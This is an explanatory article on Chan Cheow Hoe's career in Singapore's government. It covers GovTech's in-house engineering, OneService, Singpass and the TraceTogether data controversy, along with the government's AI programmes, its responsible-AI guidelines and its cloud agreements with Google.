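# Chan Cheow Hoe: career, posts in Singapore's government, and role in its use of AI

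## Who is Chan Cheow Hoe, and what posts has he held?

Chan Cheow Hoe is a technology executive who spent about ten years in Singapore's government after a career in banking and consulting. He joined in April 2014 as Government Chief Information Officer (Government CIO). In November 2018 he became Government Chief Digital Technology Officer (GCDTO), the government's adviser on digital technology and the head of its technology profession. Until early 2023 he was also Deputy Chief Executive of the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds and runs digital services for public agencies. His responsibilities included the government's in-house engineers and Singpass, the national digital identity used to log in to public and private services, and later part of the government's work on AI. He reportedly left for Google in 2024.

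The evidence for Chan's importance comes mostly from people who worked with him or admired him. In the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group appoints Government Chief Digital Technology Officer* (2018), Ng Chee Khern, then the permanent secretary in charge of digital government, called Chan "instrumental in transforming GovTech into an engineering-focused agency". Ng also credited him with the building blocks of the Singapore Government Technology Stack, a shared set of software tools and platforms on which agencies build services. Ng was announcing the promotion of a man who would report to him, so the praise is better evidence of what the government valued in Chan than of what Chan achieved. O'Reilly's *Cheow Hoe Chan*, a chapter in the book *Digital Government Excellence*, goes further and claims that he pushed the Singapore government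 to change how it works in general, not only its technology.

### The agencies he worked in

Chan's titles are hard to understand without knowing the agencies behind them, which the government reorganised twice in his first few years. The Infocomm Development Authority (IDA), which he joined in 2014, promoted Singapore's information technology and telecommunications industry and looked after the government's central systems. In October 2016 the government split IDA into two agencies. GovTech, a statutory board (a public agency with its own legal standing), took over the government's technology, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) took over developing the industry.

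GovTech's *Formation of the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group* (2017) describes the second reorganisation, which took effect on 1 May 2017. It created the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office (SNDGO) inside the Prime Minister's Office, with staff from the finance ministry, the communications ministry and an existing Smart Nation office. "Smart Nation" is the government's name for a programme, begun in late 2014, to apply digital technology across public services and the economy. SNDGO set policy and priorities, while GovTech moved from the communications ministry to the Prime Minister's Office and became the agency that carried out the plans. Together they formed the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group (SNDGG), which Ng led as permanent secretary, the senior civil servant in charge. Ng also remained chairman of GovTech's board, so one official oversaw both bodies where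 Chan would hold posts.

### Education and private career

Chan has a Bachelor of Accountancy with honours from the National University of Singapore and an MBA from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, according to IMDA's *Chan Cheow Hoe*, an official biography written for his 2014 appointment. He entered the technology field by managing technology for large companies.

In his last post at Citibank, according to the same official account, Chan was responsible for operations and technology in the bank's consumer business across 12 countries, with an organisation of more than 3,000 staff. He was later a partner in the advisory division of Ernst & Young, where he built up the practice that advised financial firms on IT. He then became Group Chief of Information Technology and Systems at CT Corporation, an Indonesian conglomerate with interests in finance, retail, media, travel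 and entertainment. He drew up IT strategy for the group's 23 companies and merged their data centres to save money.

He also held senior positions at Barclays and ABN AMRO. The announcement of his government appointment, GovTech's *IDA Appoints New Government Chief Information Officer (Government Chief Information Office)* (2014), also lists a senior position at Dell. Neither official text dates any of his private-sector jobs or describes what he did at those three companies. The Org's *Cheow Hoe Chan*, a profile on a website of organisation charts, places him at Citi from September 2000 to October 2002, in roles that included regional head of e-business. The profile gets some of his better-documented government dates wrong, so the Citi dates are uncertain.

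### Government CIO, from April 2014

IDA announced on 21 January 2014 that Chan would become Government CIO and Assistant Chief Executive, a single job with two titles, from 1 April. He was to oversee the government's central IT systems and infrastructure, and to lead the development of public services for citizens and businesses with ministries and other agencies. He reported to Jacqueline Poh, IDA's Managing Director, who said in the announcement that his experience in "large and complex businesses" would be valuable to the agency.

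Chan succeeded James Kang, who had joined IDA in 2008 and was returning to the private sector. According to GovTech, Kang had already begun to build new skills in the CIO's office, including user experience design, business analytics and Agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles and revise it as they go. The government's shared cloud and its open data site, data.gov.sg, also dated from the masterplan that Kang had helped to develop. The office had therefore begun to adopt newer methods before Chan arrived, though how far they had spread by 2014 is harder to tell.

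### Deputy Chief Executive of GovTech

When IDA split in 2016, Chan went with the government technology side. iTnews Asia's *Chan Cheow Hoe takes up advisory role in EDB* credits him and Poh with creating GovTech and bringing scattered government technology teams into one organisation. Poh was GovTech's chief executive until 1 May 2018, when Kok Ping Soon, a senior official from the manpower ministry, succeeded her. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group appoints new Chief Executive* (2018) had announced the change.

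Chan became Deputy Chief Executive sometime between October 2016, when GovTech was formed, and November 2018, but the exact date is unclear. The Org dates his GovTech service from February 2014, two months before he joined IDA. Some biographies similarly combined details from his different jobs. *Cheow Hoe Chan*, a speaker's page for a 2021 congress of APDC, the Portuguese communications association, gives his title as GCDTO at the top but "Government Chief Information Officer (CIO) / DCE of GovTech" in the text below, and lists duties that match IDA's 2014 wording almost exactly.

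His duties at GovTech are clearer than his starting date. He oversaw product management and development, the teams that decide what a digital service should do and build it. The World Bank's contributor biography, *Cheow Hoe Chan*, lists the National Digital Identity programme, which includes Singpass, among the products he oversaw.

### Government Chief Digital Technology Officer, from November 2018

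Chan became GCDTO on 1 November 2018, according to the official release. O'Reilly lists 2014 and The Org lists February 2016, but the post was in SNDGO, which did not exist until May 2017. He kept his job at GovTech and held both posts for more than four years.

The new post was broader and less hands-on than the old one. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information described the GCDTO as "head of profession for ICT [information and communication technology] engineers" and digital technology adviser to the government. A head of profession looks after the skills and supply of specialists across the whole public service. Chan was also to lead the development of the government's digital infrastructure and oversee common platforms so that agencies could share resources and their systems could work together.

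As Deputy Chief Executive of GovTech, Chan ran product development in one agency. If another agency wanted a new online service, he could be responsible for the GovTech team that built it. As GCDTO, he would consider whether that agency had capable engineers, and whether the service used common platforms or duplicated something that already existed. This example is hypothetical, but it follows the division of duties in the official release.

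He also reported to different people in the two posts: at GovTech he was deputy to Kok, while as GCDTO he reported directly to Ng, the permanent secretary of the whole group. He could therefore reach the top of SNDGG without going through his own agency's chief executive. He advised the government on technology while spending half his working time in charge of building it. This had a practical advantage, because the advice came from someone who had to deliver products. But his own agency was a main supplier in the field he advised on, and the release contains nothing on how he was to keep the two roles apart.

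In 2021 he received the Public Administration Medal (Gold), a state award for public officers. He was one of nine people to receive its ordinary civilian form that year. The Prime Minister's Office's *2021 National Day Awards Investiture Citations (English)* confirms that he still held both posts. According to the citation, he helped rebuild the public sector's digital capabilities, which made possible services designed around citizens and a prompt response to COVID-19. It also commends him for encouraging governments around the world to share what they know about digitalisation. The citation is three sentences long and does not separate his contribution from those of the agencies and teams around him.

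### The Economic Development Board, from early 2023

In early 2023 (February, according to The Org), Chan gave up the GovTech post but remained GCDTO. He became a senior adviser to the Economic Development Board (EDB), which works to attract foreign companies and investment to Singapore. His work there focused on the digital industry, and he was to help develop new reasons for global companies and skilled people to come to Singapore. EDB's managing director at the time was Jacqueline Poh, who had been his superior at IDA and had founded GovTech with him.

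Chan explained the move in a LinkedIn post that iTnews Asia quoted. He joked that he would get no sleep if he kept three roles, and wrote that he had been at GovTech for nine years and "that is a long time". (The nine years include his service at IDA, since GovTech was then a little over six years old.) He gave most weight to succession. He described the test of leadership as "how to make yourself redundant by creating a great team", and he considered his most important achievement to be that GovTech had grown a team of leaders ready to take over.

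This is Chan's own public account of his exit, and departing executives seldom air their grievances. But nothing in the record contradicts it, and the timing fits a wider change at the top of GovTech, which lost its chief executive and its long-serving deputy within a few months of each other. On 30 March 2023 the government announced that Kok would leave as well. Goh Wei Boon succeeded him as chief executive on 1 June, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Leadership change in GovTech* (2023).

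### Departure for Google, and his successors

The structure around Chan's remaining government post soon changed too. In September 2023 the government announced that SNDGG would merge with the digital development functions of the Ministry of Communications and Information. Smart Nation's *SNDGG and MCI to merge from October 2023* (2023) states that the enlarged group would formally stay within the Prime Minister's Office, but that the ministry would administer it from 23 October. The ministry took its present name, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, on 8 July 2024, according to *Guest of Honour*, a minister's biography for the Singapore International Cyber Week (SICW) conference.

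By then Chan had apparently left. The Org lists him as leaving both SNDGO and EDB in May 2024 and working at Google as a Director from June 2024. No official announcement of his departure, or statement by Google or Chan, has come to light to confirm this. The profile doesn't describe his duties at Google. It contains errors about his earlier appointments, but its date for his exit from GovTech agrees with the rest of the record, and someone else now holds the GCDTO post. The move is therefore likely, but the exact months come only from this profile, which is a weak source. There is no sign of a later post.

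By 2025 Chan's post as GCDTO had passed to Goh Wei Boon, who was also chief executive of GovTech, according to the speakers' page of an event that GovTech held that year. The date Goh became GCDTO is not on record. Chan had been second in rank at GovTech while he was GCDTO. Because Goh heads GovTech, the government's technology adviser no longer has a superior inside the agency that builds most of what he advises on. Goh also has a different background from Chan, having spent 27 years in the public service by 2023 and previously run the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, a defence ministry body that develops technology for national security.

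Chang Sau Sheong later took responsibility for GovTech's products. SICW's *Speaker*, another biography from the Cyber Week conference, lists him as the agency's Deputy Chief Executive for products and its Chief Technology Officer. He still oversees its digital products, according to GovTech's *Our team*. Like Chan, he came to GovTech from business. He had led digital work at SP Group, Singapore's electricity and gas utility, and then worked at the state-owned investment company Temasek. It is unclear whether he took over directly from Chan or someone held the job in between.

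## How did he change the way Singapore's government builds technology?

Chan helped the Singapore government start writing its own software again, after almost twenty years of buying most of it from companies. He turned a small group of programmers into a large engineering staff, had them begin with small products, and later moved them from separate apps to shared tools that any agency could use. Most accounts of how well this worked come from Chan himself.

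### The outsourcing he inherited

In 1981 the government set up the National Computer Board to computerise the civil service. Chan and Steven Miller, an emeritus professor of information systems at Singapore Management University, write in *Creating the Capacity for Digital Government* (2023) that Singapore had few IT suppliers then, so the government had to build up its own staff of engineers. In 1996 the government sold the board's engineering division to the telecommunications company Singtel but kept the project managers, according to *Singapore's Permanent Revolution*, a GovInsider interview with Chan from about 2016. "We were just a buyer," Chan said. In his view, the project managers had become contract managers, and the government's IT ability declined further every year.

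Other histories support this outline but not the date of the sale. According to the National Library Board, the computer board handed the work of building and maintaining government systems to National Computer Systems (NCS), then still its subsidiary, in 1996. The government gave up NCS completely in 1997, according to the casebook *Managing Strategic Enterprise Systems and e-Government Initiatives In Asia*, and the company now belongs to Singtel.

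Chan's figures for how much the government outsourced vary slightly. In CIO Australia's *How the Singaporean government is making digital transformation work* (2019), he put it at 95 to 98 per cent of everything in technology. He and Miller later put it at about 90 per cent of spending on IT operations, as of 2010.

He blamed the lost expertise for a series of large failures. In a 2017 talk reported in GovTech's *Project: Digital citizen–customer* (2017), he described an attempt to merge the online licensing systems of more than 20 agencies, which "did fail, spectacularly". His explanation is plausible, because a buyer who can't write software will struggle to judge whether a plan is realistic. But merging that many systems would be hard for in-house engineers too, and Chan's solution was partly to stop attempting such mergers.

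### Building a team

In an October 2016 speech, reported in GovTech's *As Agile as GovTech*, Chan recalled that he could find only seven people among 1,000 staff to form his first coding team. They were already doing small projects of their own. In GovTech's *The power of the community*, he said they feared he would shut them down when he called them together, but he told them they would be the core of a new unit, Government Digital Services (GDS).

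Mark Lim, the unit's director, gave a different account in GovInsider's *Singapore's Coolest Startup?*. He said he had started the unit without permission, working with friends alongside his day job at IDA, and that it became official once Jacqueline Poh and Chan backed it. Chan and Miller also date an experimental team of about seven people to 2010, four years before Chan joined. So GDS grew out of a group that already existed, and it expanded quickly after Chan and Poh made it official.

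The team had almost 100 members by October 2015, according to GovTech's *Improving Lives Through Data Science and Analytics* (2015), about 120 a year later and about 150 by spring 2017. Chan told CIO Australia in February 2019 that his team had reached 700, and in EY's podcast *Leading into Tomorrow* (2021) he spoke of more than 1,000 engineers. These later numbers probably cover more than GDS, since the 2021 figure was for engineers "working in the Government". Chan and Miller write that in early 2023 about a third of GovTech's roughly 3,600 staff, or about 1,200 people, worked in product development, product management and core technology. The growth was large on any of these counts, but some of the increase after 2017 may come from counting more kinds of staff.

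Chan admitted to GovInsider that the government didn't pay well and had a "dodgy image of being bureaucratic". He appealed to engineers' wish to be useful to other citizens, and gave them an office, the Hive, that looked like a technology start-up's. Lim's team also recruited through coding contests. About 200 people entered one, and the top three got jobs.

The government continued to outsource technology work. Chan told GovInsider that spending on in-house projects was a fraction of spending on outside ones, and that complex systems would still need long contracts. NCS still earned more than 69 per cent of its revenue from government contracts in its 2026 financial year, according to The Business Times. Chan wanted to change the government's position as a customer. His programmers worked in joint teams with a supplier's programmers, and the government kept the source code so it could improve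 a system later without returning to the same company.

### Starting small

Under Chan's method, a few engineers first built the simplest usable version of a service, known in software development as a minimum viable product. They tested it with users, corrected or dropped it, and extended it only if it worked. GovInsider compared this to crossing a river, where GDS would start with a rowing boat to see whether anyone wanted to cross, then try a ferry, and build the suspension bridge last.

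GovTech later had a similar funding scheme called Whitespace. According to Chan and Miller, staff with an approved idea typically got three months and up to S$50,000 to make a prototype. If the prototype met a real need and was technically feasible, they got another six months and S$100,000 for the next version. An idea that failed at the first stage therefore cost the government relatively little.

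The team used the same method on the failed licensing project, which was larger. Chan said that they left each agency's system alone and built a common front end on top, so that applicants saw a single service. The service opened with a few agencies after several months, and the team then added a few more every month.

Chan also relied on small successes to persuade the rest of the government. One senior leader had told him that a polytechnic student could do his programmers' work. Chan called his approach "guerrilla warfare" and thought that Britain's digital reformers had taken on too much by overhauling back-end systems and public services at the same time. But successful projects alone didn't give him enough influence. He told CIO Australia that a body outside a central agency has "very little moral or physical authority" over others, and that GovTech could do much more once it moved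 to the Prime Minister's Office in 2017 and had the backing of a committee of five senior ministers.

His claims about savings are harder to assess. He told GovInsider that some apps cost less than $100,000 instead of millions, and that projects took three or four months instead of three or four years. Alphr's *Singapore's startup-like approach to government is making life better for its citizens* (2017) compares $500,000 and four months with $5 million and two years. Smart Cities Connect quotes him on projects his team built for $100,000 instead of $5 million. These may be different projects, but neither GovInsider nor Alphr names them or cites an audit. A small first version also does less than a finished system, so its price isn't a fair measure of the saving unless the cost of later versions is included. Chan told CIO Australia that the government had at first spent "quite a lot of money"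 redoing old infrastructure, and that cutting costs was not the main aim.

In a 2020 survey that OpenGov Asia cites in an interview with Chan, 85 per cent of citizens and 76 per cent of businesses were very or extremely satisfied with the government's digital services. That is a good result, but the survey covered government services generally, so it doesn't show how much of the satisfaction was due to his method rather than to other work by agencies.

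### OneService: one app, many agencies

OneService, an app for reporting problems such as litter and broken footpaths, is the clearest example of Chan's approach. Residents often didn't know which agency to call. Chan told Alphr that 65 per cent of calls to the police had nothing to do with police work. The government set up the Municipal Services Office in October 2014 to coordinate the agencies (Centre for Liveable Cities, *The Municipal Services Office*). The office launched the app on 25 January 2015 (MND Link, *Three Years, Two Platforms, OneService!*, 2018).

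Chan told GovInsider that 14 agencies logged complaints on different systems. Replacing these with one shared system, he estimated, would take two years and cost tens of millions of dollars, with no guarantee of success. GDS instead built an API gateway. An API, or application programming interface, is a set way for one program to send requests to another. A resident who found a fallen tree would photograph it, mark the location and send the report from the app. The gateway would pass the report to the agency responsible, whose staff would deal with it in their existing system.

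This avoided the riskiest part of the job, because no agency had to move its records or retrain its staff. The team could also add agencies one at a time. Articles from around 2016 put the number of agencies at 8, 11 or 14. The saving of tens of millions, however, is relative to the cost of a system that was never built.

The work also went beyond the switchboard. According to GovInsider's *Inside Singapore's municipal delivery unit*, the Municipal Services Office and IDA built an internal feedback system, OneService@SG, which routed reports automatically and passed unclear cases to the office's staff. The office also named a lead agency for each type of problem (the National Parks Board for all public greenery, for example) and negotiated standards for response times. Over one year, the time taken on cases involving several agencies fell from 21 days to 13. This drop is better evidence than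 Chan's cost estimate, but the new division of responsibilities may have contributed to it as much as the software did.

### myResponder: volunteers in place of more ambulances

The idea for myResponder, an app launched in 2015, came from looking beyond the problem Chan's team had been asked to solve. As Chan told it on the EY podcast, the Singapore Civil Defence Force, which runs the emergency ambulances, was struggling to reach heart attack patients within about 10 minutes and asked his team to use data science to make better use of the fleet. The analysts reported that no arrangement of ambulances could meet the target in rush-hour traffic. A young engineer then suggested alerting people with medical training within 400 metres of the patient, so that they could start helping before the ambulance came.

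Lim gave the Civil Defence Force more of the credit, saying it already wanted to use volunteers when it met GDS and that they sketched the app together over coffee. Chan gave the building time as both three months and four months in the same podcast. By his figures, the number of registered volunteers grew from 14,000 in March 2017 to about 50,000 in 2021. He told Alphr that "many lives have been saved", but gave no number.

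### From separate apps to shared parts

Chan complained to CIO Australia that government agencies would "reinvent the wheel 50 times", because systems that looked different often did the same job. By April 2018, according to GovTech's *8 insights from Singapore's Government Chief Digital Technology Officer*, he was moving GovTech away from apps and towards microservices, which are small, single-task pieces of software that developers can combine.

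The Singapore Government Technology Stack put this into practice. Chan and Miller describe it in layers:

- Government on Commercial Cloud, underneath the stack, lets agencies run services on computers rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. GovTech sets up the security and compliance rules in advance, so that each agency doesn't have to work them out alone.
- The base layer of the stack has tools for writing, testing and releasing software. It also includes APEX, a central directory and gateway through which programs request data from other agencies.
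- The service layer has finished components, such as Singpass for logging in and GovWallet for paying out benefits.

An agency that wanted to pay a new grant online could therefore rent computing power through the government cloud, use Singpass to confirm who was applying, fetch the applicant's address through APEX and pay through GovWallet. It would only have to write the code specific to the grant.

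Much of the difficulty was in policy. When GovTech began in 2016, government rules still barred the commercial cloud for nearly all internal work, so GovTech had to agree new rules with SNDGO. By December 2022 the cloud platforms carried over 600 government digital services. The two bodies also had to decide which agency was responsible for each type of data. Government databases might hold as many as 20 copies of one person's address. The government then made the immigration authority the official keeper of citizens' and permanent residents' addresses and had its systems send changes to the other databases. Chan and Miller write that a request for another agency's data could take up to a year before 2017 or 2018, and that most now take a few days. Chan was writing about his own organisation, but other officials could dispute so specific a change if it were wrong.

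Singpass is the most widely used of these shared parts. It already existed when Chan joined, and his teams extended it. According to OpenGov Asia, it had more than 4.2 million users around the end of 2021, or almost 97 per cent of citizens and permanent residents aged 15 and above. They could use it with over 460 government agencies and private organisations, and it handled about 300 million personal and corporate transactions a year. However, people who need a government service may have little choice about using it.

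According to UNDP's *Why Singapore is building digital public goods* (2022), GovTech also published the code for two of its tools so that other governments could reuse them. One checks whether websites work for people with disabilities, and the other verifies academic certificates.

### TraceTogether and the police

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the engineers Chan had gathered quickly built tools for contact tracing. TraceTogether, which GovTech released on 20 March 2020, used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, so that health officials could find people exposed to the virus. Chan and Miller write that GovTech's engineers built the first working version in four weeks. Others designed a wearable token for people without suitable phones, and a small team built a prototype of SafeEntry, the system for checking in at shops and other public places, within a couple of weeks.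 Chan told OpenGov Asia that TraceTogether and SafeEntry were among his teams' achievements. By February 2021, these and other digital tools had cut the average time for contact tracing from four days to less than one and a half, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021).

Ministers had assured the public that the government would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021, Desmond Tan, Minister of State for Home Affairs, told Parliament that the police could obtain it under the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Smart Nation, explained that the police could order a person to produce a phone or token for a criminal investigation (Balakrishnan,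 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). He said, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

The opposition leader, Pritam Singh (2021), told Parliament that some people found this hard to believe. Another opposition MP, Sylvia Lim (2021), said that several ministers had given "blanket assurances" since at least mid-2020. The government admitted its error on 8 January. Balakrishnan took "full responsibility" in Parliament on 2 February (TODAY, *TraceTogether data use*, 2021), and Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong told the BBC in March that "we made a mistake" (Mothership, 2021). There is no evidence that Chan decided on police access or gave any of the assurances.

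That February, Parliament passed a law that limited use of the data to contact tracing, except for police investigations and court cases in seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. The government also had to delete the data when the systems were no longer needed. It had done so by 1 February 2024, according to the ministry's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), except for data from one murder case in May 2020, which the police will keep indefinitely.

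Ten months after Tan's disclosure, on the EY podcast, Chan quoted a senior minister, whom he didn't name, on the need to use technology so that "we do things for the people and not to the people". Chan added that most people were afraid the government would use technology against them.

TraceTogether helped people, if the figures on faster tracing are right. Its designers also took some care over privacy. Balakrishnan said the app collected no location data, kept its records encrypted on the user's device and deleted them after 25 days. But the legal scholar Hui Yun Chan (2026), in *Legal preparedness in implementing digital contact tracing apps in managing public health threats*, cites a technical study that found that the encryption could be reversed and warned that Google might be able to track users' locations.

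TraceTogether was arguably something the government did *to* people. Only 25 per cent of the population had taken it up by June 2020, and Hui Yun Chan writes that the government made it compulsory that October. Residents then had to carry the app or a token, and the police could demand the data even though ministers were saying they could not. The law narrowed that power, but by then more than 80 per cent of the population had the app or the token.

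Harvard's HKS Student Policy Review argues that the mistake was leaving the legal and social consequences out of the development process. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the small-first method. Testing an early version with users can show within weeks whether they want an app and can use it, but it won't show what the police may lawfully do with the data, so someone has to ask that before the launch.

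## How did AI enter his remit, and what did he say about its use and safeguards?

AI became part of Chan's work gradually, as another kind of software for the government's engineers to build. The World Bank's biography of him as GCDTO doesn't list AI among his duties. But by late 2021 SNDGG, the group in which he held both his posts, was running a government-wide AI programme. In 2023 he publicly backed wider use of AI and cloud computing. His recorded remarks on AI are few, and the main safeguards of those years came from another agency, IMDA.

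### Early cases: Ask Jamie and the Circle Line

In his first known decision about AI, Chan preferred a simple system to a sophisticated one. He described the decision in a June 2016 article, carried by Malay Mail, about improving search on government websites. His staff looked at products ranging from "intelligent" lists of frequently asked questions to "complex cognitive computing", a phrase then common for systems meant to interpret language and reason over large collections of text. He wrote that their first instinct was to try the most complex products. After studying what agencies needed, they chose an inexpensive virtual assistant called Ask Jamie, which they built with a small company in four months.

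Analysts first used data from each agency's website to find the questions visitors asked most. Ask Jamie then brought together the answers to those questions and to likely follow-ups. Someone who asked how to renew a passport, for instance, might also learn the fee and the waiting time. On this description, Ask Jamie was AI in a modest sense. It had to match each visitor's question to a known one, but it didn't compose new answers as ChatGPT does. Staff could therefore check its answers in advance, although it might still give a visitor the answer to a different question.

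Chan's reasons were cost and caution. "We cannot afford to take unrealistic risks with bleeding edge innovation," he wrote. He said Ask Jamie saved time on customer service, but he did not give its price or say how often it answered correctly. The article is still valuable because it is in his own words, while most later reports paraphrase his remarks on AI.

The Circle Line case involved no AI. Chan described it at a course on digital government in April 2018, according to GovTech. In November 2016, trains on this metro line suffered repeated signalling faults that the operators and transport authorities couldn't explain. Three GovTech data analysts, whose own journeys the breakdowns had disrupted, volunteered to help. They plotted a fairly small dataset of train identity numbers, locations, and arrival and departure times, and found that one train was interfering with the signals of others.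 Service returned to normal once that train was off the line.

Plotting the movements of all the trains together can reveal that one particular train was nearby each time a fault occurred, whereas a list of faults shows only which trains had trouble. In this case, people drew the charts and recognised the pattern; no software learned from the data or made a prediction. Chan didn't present it as AI. He concluded that "small datasets, used properly, can be very effective too".

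In the same talk, he gave another example of simple automation, an app called Moments of Life that was due that June. When parents registered a birth, it would prompt them to apply for a baby bonus, if they were eligible, and tell them which vaccinations the child needed. A fixed rule is enough for that. In these years Chan was mostly interested in whether a tool solved the problem cheaply, and he did not single out AI in his examples.

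### The government's AI programme in 2021

The fullest account of AI during Chan's time as GCDTO is his interview with OpenGov Asia. The interview is undated, but it mentions the launch of the National AI Programme in Government in November 2021 and gives spending for the 2021 financial year as an estimate, so it probably dates from between that November and early 2022.

The interview is a poor guide to Chan's opinions. OpenGov Asia paraphrases him throughout and leaves most of the passage on AI unattributed. The passage begins by calling AI "the next frontier", a phrase the government had already used in Smart Nation Singapore's 2019 *National AI Strategy*. In the only remark about AI that is clearly his, Chan acknowledged that Singapore had made some progress with its main AI projects and products but had more to do. The rest is best read as the government's account of its own programme.

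Benjamin Chiang, EY's government and public sector leader for Southeast Asia, used the same phrase in November 2021 on the podcast that EY recorded with Chan, saying that "the next frontier is really AI". Chan then spoke about health care, transport and sustainability. He agreed that data was important and called technology "the only hope" for such problems, but he never mentioned AI.

The government was already using AI before the programme began. Software transcribed speeches in Parliament, and computer vision, which extracts information from images, helped detect people drowning in public swimming pools. Residents could report municipal problems to a chatbot on messaging services instead of using the OneService app. The new programme was meant to spread AI more widely and build the government's ability to use it. The government expected to spend over S$500 million on AI across the public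 sector in the 2021 financial year, but there is no sign that Chan controlled this money.

Two projects were to show other agencies what AI could do:

- The Urban Redevelopment Authority, which plans land use, was developing an AI assistant to help its planners make the city more adaptable and sustainable.
- JumpStart, a platform for job seekers, used recommendation engines, which rank options by how well they seem to suit a person. It suggested jobs and skills to complement the advice of career coaches.

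Both projects were designed to assist staff, who would still do the job themselves. OpenGov Asia reports no results for either, so its coverage shows only what the government intended.

The Video Analytics System was closer to Chan's usual method, because GovTech built it once for many agencies to use. It helped them run software that extracts information from video. During the pandemic, the government used it to develop Safe Distance@Parks in less than four days. The website showed how crowded parks and nature reserves were. That speed supports Chan's argument for shared components. Measuring a crowd doesn't require identifying anyone in it, but agencies could use a general video system for more intrusive purposes. The interview doesn't cover what limits applied.

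Estate management was another area of experiment. In a building owned by JTC, the agency that develops industrial estates, the air conditioning adjusted automatically in response to sensor readings to save energy. The same data helped staff predict when fans or compressors would fail.

SNDGG also organised talks and courses to teach officers about AI, planned training for different levels of knowledge and released an AI Playbook for them to consult.

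The interview doesn't mention Singpass face verification, which compares a live scan of a user's face with a photograph on government file. Chan oversaw the national identity programme at GovTech, and face verification was arguably the most sensitive use of AI connected with his work, because people can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. His opinion of this risk is not on record.

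### Who was responsible for the safeguards

"Responsible AI" is the Singapore government's term for using AI safely, fairly and accountably. OpenGov Asia's interview lists several measures under this heading, most of them IMDA's rather than GovTech's.

| Measure | Responsible body | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model AI Governance Framework, second edition (2020) | IMDA, with the Personal Data Protection Commission | National guidance on using AI responsibly |
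| Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations | IMDA | Helping organisations put the guidance into practice |
| Compendium of Use Cases, two volumes | IMDA | Examples for organisations to follow |
| AI governance testing framework, then in development | IMDA | Helping developers and owners to be open about how their systems work |
| AI Playbook and training | SNDGG | Teaching public officers about AI |

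GovTech's job was to apply the national guidance inside government. According to GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025), the agency turns the Model Framework's guidelines on fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability into engineering processes and tools. At the time of Chan's interview, the government was still adapting the framework for its own use. This work was the closest to his responsibilities, but the interview doesn't name the people who did it.

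These measures were guidelines, and OpenGov Asia doesn't explain who would check that an agency followed them or what would happen if it didn't. Google contributed to both the Model Framework and the self-assessment guide, according to a 2022 release from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), *SNDGG Partners with Google Cloud to Enhance AI Innovation in Singapore*. Companies that build AI have expertise regulators need, but they also have an interest in keeping the guidance easy to follow.

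### Generative AI and the agreements with Google

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, reached the public service just as Chan's role was shrinking. He had left GovTech's management in early 2023 but was still GCDTO. On 9 May that year, Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of Smart Nation, told Parliament in a written reply that systems like ChatGPT could improve government chatbots' answers. Teo (2023) explained in *Leverage new AI technologies in Government services* that the government would first have to test whether the answers were accurate and reliable. The public service had also introduced guidelines for officers who used such tools, to clarify who was accountable and to protect data.

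Teo didn't say who wrote the guidelines. As the government's technology adviser, Chan may have been consulted, but no source shows that he was.

Open Government Products, an experimental team within GovTech, built Pair, a chatbot that helps civil servants with writing and research. In *Singapore partners with Google Cloud to accelerate national AI strategy*, Yeo described it as a secure alternative to tools such as ChatGPT. No source credits Chan with a part in Pair.

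In August 2022, SNDGG and Google Cloud signed a memorandum of understanding to develop AI applications together, train officers and work on AI governance. According to MDDI's release, the National AI Office, a unit of SNDGG, led the collaboration. The release quotes the office's director, Chng Zhenzhi, but doesn't mention Chan.

Chan's office (SNDGO) and Google Cloud launched the Artificial Intelligence Government Cloud Cluster on 31 May 2023. MDDI's *Launch of the Artificial Intelligence Government Cloud Cluster* (2023) describes a set of computing resources in Singapore that runs on Google's cloud. Agencies could train AI models on its specialised chips or adapt existing models. Staff with limited technical skills could build chatbots and search tools. The cluster's safeguards included access controls, content moderation and a way to check the sources behind a model's answers for bias.

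GovTech was the first agency to use the cluster. MDDI wrote that the Pair team was "exploring" Google's models, while Google Cloud's country director, Sherie Ng, told The Edge Singapore that the team was already using the cluster. At first the arrangement gave Google an advantage over its rivals. Techgoondu's *Singapore sets up AI sandboxes with Google Cloud to boost adoption* (2023) reported that agencies could choose among suppliers for ordinary cloud services, but only Google had approval to offer AI services through the cluster.

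Chan spoke at the Google summit where the launch took place, and a photograph in Yeo's article shows him among the leaders at the announcement, though MDDI's release doesn't name him. ZDNET's *Singapore puts AI on the cloud to boost public sector deployment* paraphrases his speech. He named generative AI as one of the most important shifts in technology, along with cloud computing and software that customers rent online. He warned that old systems, a shortage of skills and outdated policies could set Singapore back further than it had advanced. He presented the government's push for AI and cloud computing as a response to these problems.

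According to Nicole Lim, in *SNDGO and Google Cloud to accelerate AI adoption in public sector*, Chan also said the government recognised that adopting technology slowly would set it back by a decade. He gave the commercial cloud as an example and said that industry and regulators had to work together. In his 2016 article, he had warned against taking risks with new technology. The two positions are compatible, since an agency can adopt a technology early and still start with a small trial, but by 2023 he was giving more weight to the harm caused by delay.

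Chan also said that people cared more about trust and safety than they had a few years earlier, and no longer tolerated an online service going down for even an hour. He said the government had to protect citizens and make its systems trustworthy, or nobody would want to use them. ZDNET reports these remarks as being about digital services in general, with cybersecurity as the main example, so it would be a stretch to read them as a position on the particular risks of AI.

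Chan reportedly joined Google about a year after the summit. No source links his move to the 2022 or 2023 agreement, or shows that he negotiated either.

The summit is also the last time he is known to have discussed AI in public. No statement he made about AI while at Google has come to light. He also has no known statements, from any part of his career, on AI safety as a research field, on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) or on the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe. Senior staff at large companies often don't comment publicly on such questions, so his silence is not evidence of any particular view.

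### AI in the public service since 2024

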